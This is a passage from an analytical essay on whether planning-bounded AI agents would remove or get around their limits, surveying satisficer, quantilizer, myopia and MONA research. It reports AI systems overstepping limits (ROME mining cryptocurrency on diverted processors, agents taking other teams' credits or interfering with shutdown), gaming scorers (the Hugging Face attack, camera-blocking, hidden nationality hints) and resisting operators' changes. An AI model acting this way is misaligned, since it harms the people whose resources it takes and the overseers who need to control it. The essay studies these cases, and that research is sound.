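One reader objected that Armstrong had created the problem by leaving the target out of the utility function. The agent's utility still rises with every extra paperclip, so its values give it no reason to respect the target. The reader compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and lives under the law, but can exempt himself from it whenever he likes.

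If Sally's utility stopped rising at nine paperclips, she would value the two prizes equally. Her expected utility would be 8.5 whether or not she changed her decision rule, so she would have no reason to change it. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximiser, with a limit on its utility. In the end, he and the reader agreed about how both agents would behave and disagreed only about which to call a satisficer.

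An agent with the target in its utility function still has an incentive to plan better, because doing so could make success slightly more certain. The same is true of Bostrom's maximiser with a goal of 32 paperclips. Armstrong's satisficer would stop at a sufficient chance of success, but it has no reason to prevent a maximiser from replacing it.

Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect only if every successor it would choose to build thinks similarly in that respect. A satisficer is reflectively consistent because it approves of building another satisficer, but it is not reflectively stable because it may also approve of building a maximiser. To make a planning bound reflectively stable, designers would need an agent that approves only of successors with the same bound.

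### Aiming for a range

Armstrong later described a type of agent that can have reason not to become a maximiser. The agent in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) wants its expected utility to fall within a range, so it is a satisficer with an upper limit as well as a lower one.

In his example, the range is 4 to 6, and three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance will remove one action, and the agent will choose between the other two. A maximiser would get 5, 10 or 10, for an average of about 8.3, which is above the range. An agent that chose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0 would average exactly 5. These preferences are circular, so no maximiser has them, but they suit this agent because they keep its average within the range.

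An agent with reason not to become a maximiser may still have reason to change. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11 instead. If chance removes the 11, the agent can't reach its range with the remaining actions. The circular plan still averages 5, so the agent has reason to commit to that plan before it learns which action is gone. A participant in the discussion calls the design "highly unstable" and expects that it will usually turn into something else very quickly.

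This agent may also want to avoid information. If it wanted its confidence in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, it would have reason not to watch a videotape that settled the matter. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because this agent isn't trying to maximise expected utility. It might refuse a deeper search for the same reason.

But it might just as well accept one. Suppose an agent in the two-jobs example wants an expected utility between 2.5 and 3.5. The small job is worth 3, which is acceptable. The agent could also buy the upgrade, then take the large job one time in seven and the small job otherwise:

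−1 + (1/7 × 10) + (6/7 × 3) = 3

Armstrong says the design's weakness is that an extreme plan is equally acceptable as long as the agent mixes in enough deliberate inefficiency. A participant who explains the design in the discussion concedes that it "isn't really any better" than a satisficer.

### Choosing at random from the better options

A quantilizer limits how hard an agent pursues its goal by making it choose partly at random. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A base distribution gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction.

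Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution means scaling up the remaining probabilities by 1/q. For any action, therefore:

chance that the quantilizer picks it ≤ chance in the base distribution / q

Taylor's main guarantee follows from this. If actions can cause harm that the utility function omits, the expected harm from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is at most ten times the expected harm from choosing actions at random from the base distribution. With q = 0.01, it is at most a hundred times as much.

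If the base distribution gives removing a planning bound a probability of 1 in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will remove the bound at most one time in a hundred, whereas a maximiser that ranked removal highest would do it every time. The probability that the quantilizer turns itself into a maximiser is limited in the same way. MIRI explains that maximising may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. *Mild optimization*, an online reference entry, treats this as the key advantage of quantilizers over satisficers, though it describes the idea only as possible progress towards a stable design.

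A quantilizer's protection comes from its base distribution, and the main difficulty is finding one that can be trusted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this problem and compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. One answer is to base the distribution on what people normally do. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to penalise some possible failures, but is less likely to overlook mistakes the teacher often makes.

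A base distribution modelled on human behaviour would protect a planning bound poorly, because people often buy faster computers and raise the search depth of their programs. If such actions made up 5 per cent of the base distribution and all ranked in the top tenth, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose one of them half the time. Designers would have to deliberately make such actions rare in the base distribution.

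A small chance of removing the bound also grows over repeated decisions. A quantilizer with a 1 in 100 chance of removing its bound at each decision has about a 39 per cent chance of having removed it after 50 independent decisions. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in situations where normal actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Myopic agents that look beyond the present

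Designs with a short objective seem more promising, because an agent has nothing to gain from rewards it doesn't count. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, considers whether such agents would act as though only the present mattered. Its test is a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode (one run of its task) and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode should press the button every time.

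An agent that cares only about the current episode might still refrain from pressing the button if it knows that the agent in every other episode thinks the same way. If they all press it, each gets 1 and loses 10, for a total of −9, whereas each gets 0 if none of them does. The agent can't affect its predecessor's choice, but if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor did, it would refrain.

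This kind of cooperation could also lead an agent to deepen its successor's planning. If an upgrade lowers the current agent's reward by 1 and raises the next agent's by 6, each agent in a series that always upgrades gets 5 more than each agent in a series that never does. Each agent would give up some reward for an upgrade that benefits only the next one, expecting that its predecessor did the same.

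An agent may also be unsure which step it is in. If pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance it is past that step has reason not to press. In another case from the essay, an earlier agent simulates the current one to decide whether to let it exist, and the current agent might give up some reward for the earlier agent's benefit. A myopic agent could also have the wrong goal, such as never pressing the button, because any sequence of actions fits some short-term goal.

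The essay suggests looking for a "dumb decision theory" that would ignore considerations of this kind. An agent using it would never treat its copies' likely cooperation as a reason to cooperate, never doubt which step it was in, and never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. Ordinary causal decision theory fails this last requirement because other decision theories do better on many problems, which could give an agent reason to switch. One commenter doubts that anyone could guarantee the requirement, because long-term values seem likely to prevail as an agent keeps reasoning.

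### Short-term training and far-sighted behaviour

Agents can also end up acting for the future without reasoning about it at all. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
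| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating is therefore like making an upgrade that brings a small loss now and a larger gain later. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agents were supposed to learn from the current reward only. An agent that did so should have defected every time.

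A simple learning method almost never produced cooperation, but Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, produced it in three of five runs. In those runs the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent couldn't see its previous action but usually repeated it, so cooperation tended to earn 0 when the agent was in the habit of cooperating, and defection tended to earn −½ when it was in the habit of defecting. Q-learning partly credited the current action with rewards that came from the previous one.

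Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only the current reward. But learners that had cooperated earlier had higher scores at replacement time, so cooperation often spread. It spread more in larger populations and with more frequent replacement.

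Moving the learners between copies of the environment greatly reduced the effect, because the benefit of one learner's cooperation then went to another. But with ten learners and replacement after every step, they still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The same remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had led the system to change its users' interests faster and further.

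These tests were deliberately simple, the agents had no planner, and five runs are too few to estimate how often Q-learning goes wrong. But they do show that a designer can set an agent's discount factor to 0 and still get behaviour that serves later rewards. If deeper planning raised later scores, population-based training could spread it in the same way, without any learner calculating that it was worthwhile.

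### Wanting to keep a bound and not caring about it

Krueger and colleagues, discussing systems that could change people's preferences, note that an agent with no incentive to change something may have no incentive to preserve it either. They often favour an agent with neither incentive, because they don't want it to block preference changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

An agent that is indifferent to its planning bound may not keep it. Suppose an agent's objective counts only the first two steps of the two-jobs example, so it earns 3 from the small job. A software update would save it 0.1 in running costs and also raise its planning depth from 2 to 4. The agent accepts, because 3.1 is more than 3. An agent that counted the loss of its bound as −2 would refuse, because the update would leave it with 1.1.

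Losing the bound changes nothing at first, because the agent still has a short objective and takes the small job. But only that objective then keeps it from acting on longer plans, and the objective may be no better protected than the bound was. An agent that counts only the current step gains nothing from making its successor short-sighted too, while an agent with a long-term goal usually has reason to make its successors share that goal. Accidental changes could therefore go mostly from short objectives to long ones, and the short objective could be lost over many updates.

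*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* supports Yudkowsky's view that making agents unwilling to modify themselves should be more reliable than trying to stop them. But an agent that values its planning bound may also resist operators who want to raise its planning depth. If it assigns a utility of −2 to losing the bound, whoever causes the loss, it has reason to give up as much as 2 units of utility to stop the operators. Designers could have the agent count only removals it carries out itself, but it would then have no reason to prevent anyone else from removing the bound.

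### Using a deeper planner elsewhere

An agent that values its own bound may still have reason to get the benefits of deeper planning from another planner. Suppose an agent in the two-jobs example counts every payment, but counts raising its own planning depth as a loss of 8. The upgrade is then worth 9 − 8 = 1, so the agent refuses it. But if it can pay a separate depth-4 planner 0.5 to work out which job to take, it can take the large job at once and net 9.5 without raising its own depth.

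Several readers of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pointed out that a satisficer with no access to its own code could build a maximiser instead. One reader thinks that a simple way to reach a target will fairly often involve building a helper that gathers resources, and warns that the helper may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has reached its target. *Mild optimization* similarly says that people might at some stage build an artificial general intelligence because that is less work than doing a job themselves.

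An agent can also use time and memory to get around a limit on search depth. The large job yields 10 in its fourth step, so a depth-2 search from the start misses it. But if the agent imagines being two steps into the job and searches from there, it finds the 10. It can store that number and use it as the edge estimate in a new depth-2 search from the start. That search scores the large job at 0 + 0 + 10 = 10, the same as a single depth-4 search would.

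With ten options at each step, an agent that chains two-step searches to look four steps ahead would have to search from 100 positions and examine 100 continuations from each. That makes 10,000 sequences, as many as in a full depth-4 search. A limit on total computation could prevent this, but a limit of two steps per search would not. The agent would still need a reason to run the extra searches, and a depth-2 planner that estimates the value of everything beyond its second step as zero might not find one. It could acquire the habit in training if storing intermediate results had led to better scores.

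The designs differ in how well they deal with both problems:

| Design | Reason to remove its own bound? | Reason to use a deeper planner elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser with a long objective and a locked depth setting | Yes, if deeper planning would help | Yes, if deeper planning would help |
| The same maximiser, but valuing its own bound | Not if it values the bound enough | Yes, unless its values also cover other planners |
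| Satisficer | Only if it can't reach its target otherwise, though it may do so anyway | Only if it can't reach its target otherwise, though it may do so anyway |
| Quantilizer | It seldom acts on one if removal is rare in the base distribution | It seldom acts on one if such help is rare in the base distribution |
| Agent that counts only the current step | Only if the benefit comes within that step | Only if the benefit comes within that step |
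| LCDT agent, which ignores its influence on its later decisions | No | Yes, if it models the planner as ordinary software |

A short objective deals with both problems the same way, because no planner, inside the agent or outside it, can earn the agent a reward that its objective doesn't count. An outside planner could still help the agent earn more within the horizon, just as an upgrade could, for example by revealing a job that pays 5 in the second step.

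For an agent with a long objective, the values that protect its bound would have to cover planning that other systems do for it. *Mild optimization* similarly proposes counting the optimising done by anything the agent creates as part of the agent's own. It is hard to decide which systems to count. The entry leaves open whether to include even a thermostat, which steers part of the world towards a chosen result. A rule against using any planner that looks more than two steps ahead would also stop the agent from asking its operators for advice, since people routinely plan further ahead.

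## What experiments and incidents with AI systems show

Trained AI systems sometimes act against limits on their running time, computing power or budget. These cases are only indirect evidence about limits on planning, because a language model usually has no search-depth setting that it could raise, and more time or processors may or may not let it plan further ahead.

When a system gets round such a limit, there are at least three possible explanations. It may value extra capacity for whatever it does later, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. It may want the capacity only to finish the current task. Or it may be repeating something it learned in training, for example from the many programmers who respond to a timeout by raising it. If extra capacity would not help with the current task, a system with a general preference for capacity would still take it, while a system that cared only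 about the task would leave it. A system acting from habit might also take it.

### A time limit and some diverted processors

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024, is a well-known early example. The system uses language models such as GPT-4o to propose machine learning research, edit the code for an experiment, run it and write a paper about the results. In one case, when its experiments hit a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Sakana AI describes such behaviour as occasional and gives no rate.

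The system may have raised the time limit to finish its experiment, or out of habit, because raising a timeout is an ordinary fix. Editing the experiment's code was the system's job, and nothing in the released code or instructions indicated that it should leave the time limit alone. In another run, the system wrote code that repeatedly launched itself, which did nothing for the research and looks more like a programming mistake than an attempt to gain capacity.

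*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how an Alibaba-affiliated team built ROME, a language model for software work. During reinforcement learning, ROME practised tasks by running code in a closed-off environment. One morning a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the alerts recurred across several runs, at times that matched episodes in which ROME was running code. The team found that ROME had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and had used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

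The team says the tasks neither asked for this behaviour nor required it, so it is hard to explain as a means of completing them. A general preference for resources would explain it better, as would a pattern the agent learned from code or happened on during trial and error. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training but does not identify a goal it served or give a figure for how often it happened. Mining also took computing power away from training. The money could have paid for more computing power later, but nothing in the team's account suggests that the agent planned this.

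### Changing whether a shortcut is useful

Incidents like these can't separate the three explanations, because nobody varied what the agent stood to gain. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, did vary it. They gave ten language models seven tasks in a simulated workplace, each with an official route and a shortcut. Four of the tasks involved computing resources or continued running:

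- Submit a job to a cluster of processors before a deadline. The shortcut was to use someone else's account, which had a larger allowance.
- Cover a shortfall in cloud-computing credits. The shortcut was to take another team's credits.
- Save the progress of a training run that cost controls were about to stop. The shortcut was to interfere with the controls.
- Finish an analysis before a virtual machine closed down. The shortcut was to interfere with the closure.

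Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, which makes 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. The published rates and differences imply these counts for each condition:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
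| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes described as existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is the most important result. When permitted to take the shortcut, the models almost never did so unless it helped with the task. This is evidence against a habit that operates regardless of its results. It is weaker evidence against a strong general preference for capacity, because the tasks were short and the models had no later use for spare credits or running time.

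Blocking the official route had the largest effect, since the shortcut was then the only way to finish. A satisficer would behave like this if it could reach its target only by the shortcut, and so would a maximiser that counted breaking a rule as a moderate loss. Even with the official route blocked, the models took no shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs, although some may have looked for a way past the rules without finding one.

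All the models faced the same incentives but responded very differently. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, though they made up a fifth of the runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. This fits Thorstad's argument that an agent's other values can outweigh the usefulness of a resource, though the models may also differ in how well they spot shortcuts. Results also varied by task. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 cases, and the other four produced 13 in 960 runs. Those four include the processor job, which comes closest to a request for more computing power.

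Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had language models check the records of the 86 cases. In 83 of them, the check found evidence that the model had taken a shortcut for the sake of its task. In 78 of those, the model linked the shortcut to the task in its messages, and in 74 it had tried the official route first. For example, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after trying the official route. It took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

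These records suggest that the models acted to complete the task at hand, but a model's messages may not reveal why it acted. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues leave the motives open and report no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. Fairly small details of the situation also affected whether the models took shortcuts. In a follow-up where the official route was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when they were reminded of the rules, and also to 4 of 18 when they had an accepted way to report that the task was stuck. With only 18 runs in each condition, the size of the effect is uncertain.

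### Crossing boundaries for a score

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged messages on a shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

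METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would grade the agents' work. This is a narrower motive than wanting power or computing capacity. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by accident and were looking for a way to get a passing grade anyway, so their position resembled the blocked-route condition in *Instrumental Choices*.

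METR reports that the agents worked together to reach milestones none could have reached alone, and that one agent handed out work to many others. An agent can therefore benefit from a great deal of extra thinking without changing its own limits, much like an agent that keeps its planning limit but consults a deeper planner. Here the extra thinking seems to have been a means to a better score.

That explanation doesn't cover everything. Some agents risked their own scores on experiments to get information for the group, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own task. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read, and they relied heavily on AI systems they describe as often unreliable to analyse them. Their account of the agents' motives is the best available for this incident, but it is still an interpretation of what the agents wrote.

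### How training changes the answers

If reinforcement learning teaches models that seeking resources and avoiding oversight are useful, signs of this should become more common during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this trend in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. They gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts, on subjects such as avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. A language model judged whether each answer expressed the relevant kind of reasoning.

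The rate was 25 per cent after the model had learned from example answers, and 38 per cent after further training on which answers people prefer. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The rate peaked at 46 per cent early in that stage and ended at 12 per cent. In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 36 per cent after the first of these stages to 22 per cent after the last.

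More reinforcement learning therefore did not steadily produce more of this reasoning. The pattern is consistent with learned habits that one stage of training strengthens and another weakens. It is little evidence of whether the model would seek better planning, since none of the prompts concerned computing power or cognition, and the model could only write answers, not act on them. The measurements are also rough, as a second judge agreed with the first on 69 per cent of answers on average and on only 55 per cent at the peak.

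### Training that gives no credit for later steps

Designers could also try to remove the incentive during training. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this in *MONA*, using a method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. The overseer can look far ahead when judging an action, but must not base the approval on how the action turns out. This approval works much like an edge estimate supplied from outside to a one-step planner, and the researchers prove that with perfect approval the method finds an optimal policy.

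*MONA* compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, each of which lets an agent earn reward through a trick that takes more than one step. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote up to ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. Across ten training runs, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. They earned high measured reward, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with the *MONA* method earned less measured reward and wrote better programs.

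In the second environment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and its decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The *MONA* agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and their decisions did not change when the nationality did.

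The third environment was a grid where an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. The agent could exploit this in an unintended way by blocking the camera with one box, then pushing both boxes in. An agent that optimised one step at a time used a single box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Lengthening the horizon in this set-up makes the planner search further and also makes later rewards count, so the experiment can't separate the effects of planning depth and objective horizon.

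In the two language-model environments, both methods received exactly the same rewards, so the difference in behaviour came from whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. This is good evidence that removing credit for later steps can stop training from teaching a multi-step trick. However, the environments were built to contain such tricks. In a further environment, the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders in a series of auctions to collude, but the bidders tried colluding for a while and then settled on the same honest bidding as under *MONA*.

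The protection also has gaps. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task, the hints about nationality came back. The method doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, and it doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid longer ones, because the first step of a longer trick may happen to earn an immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that other parts of a training set-up can also let later rewards influence the agent again.

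The drawback is that agents do not learn good strategies that their overseer fails to appreciate. The researchers cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They advise against using the method on current systems because they think developers can still detect and correct most unwanted behaviour in them.

No agent in these experiments could buy a better planner. In the two-jobs example, an overseer who knew the true values would lead the agent to score the large job at 10, the upgrade at 9 and the small job at 3. The agent would take the large job at once, because the overseer had already done the planning.

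### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave an agent a choice about its own planning ability. In a direct test, researchers would offer an agent a deeper planner, tell it what it would have to give up in return, and let it refuse. They would repeat the test with versions of the agent that differed only in their planning limits.

The two jobs could serve as the task, since an agent that would otherwise take the small job gains from the upgrade at any price below 7. Researchers could raise the price until the agent stopped buying, and compare the result with these predictions:

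| Version of the agent | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Objective counts only two steps | Refuses at any price above zero |
| Search stops at two steps, with an edge estimate of zero | Refuses at any price above zero, although it would gain |
| Search stops at two steps, with an edge estimate learned from trials at several depths, including 4 | Buys at prices below about 7 |
| Runtime cuts the search short, but occasionally lets it reach depth 4 | Buys at prices below about 7, if it learns from those longer searches |
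| Training rewarded only quick results | Refuses if it learned a short-term goal; may buy if it has a long-term goal and can plan for it |
| World model leaves out everything after the second step | Refuses until surprises reveal the gap |

The test would need several controls. Some trials should offer a useless upgrade at the same price, to catch agents that buy anything labelled an upgrade. Others should use a task in which planning beyond the second step brings no benefit. An agent that bought the deeper planner there might be acting from habit or might want it for later tasks, so researchers should compare agents that expect more tasks with agents that don't. Offering a free adviser would show whether the agent wanted a better planner or only a better plan. Researchers should also tell the agent explicitly that buying is allowed, because otherwise it could be refusing out of obedience.

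The first experiments could use planners like HaM-World, because an operator can change their depth with one number and they have not learned from human writing. Researchers could then offer language models a longer time limit or more room for reasoning in exchange for some of the task's reward. Those results would be harder to interpret, since language models are trained on plenty of code in which people raise limits, and probably on many stories about AI systems that seek power. The models may also recognise the test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear cases of this in their 1,680 runs, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.
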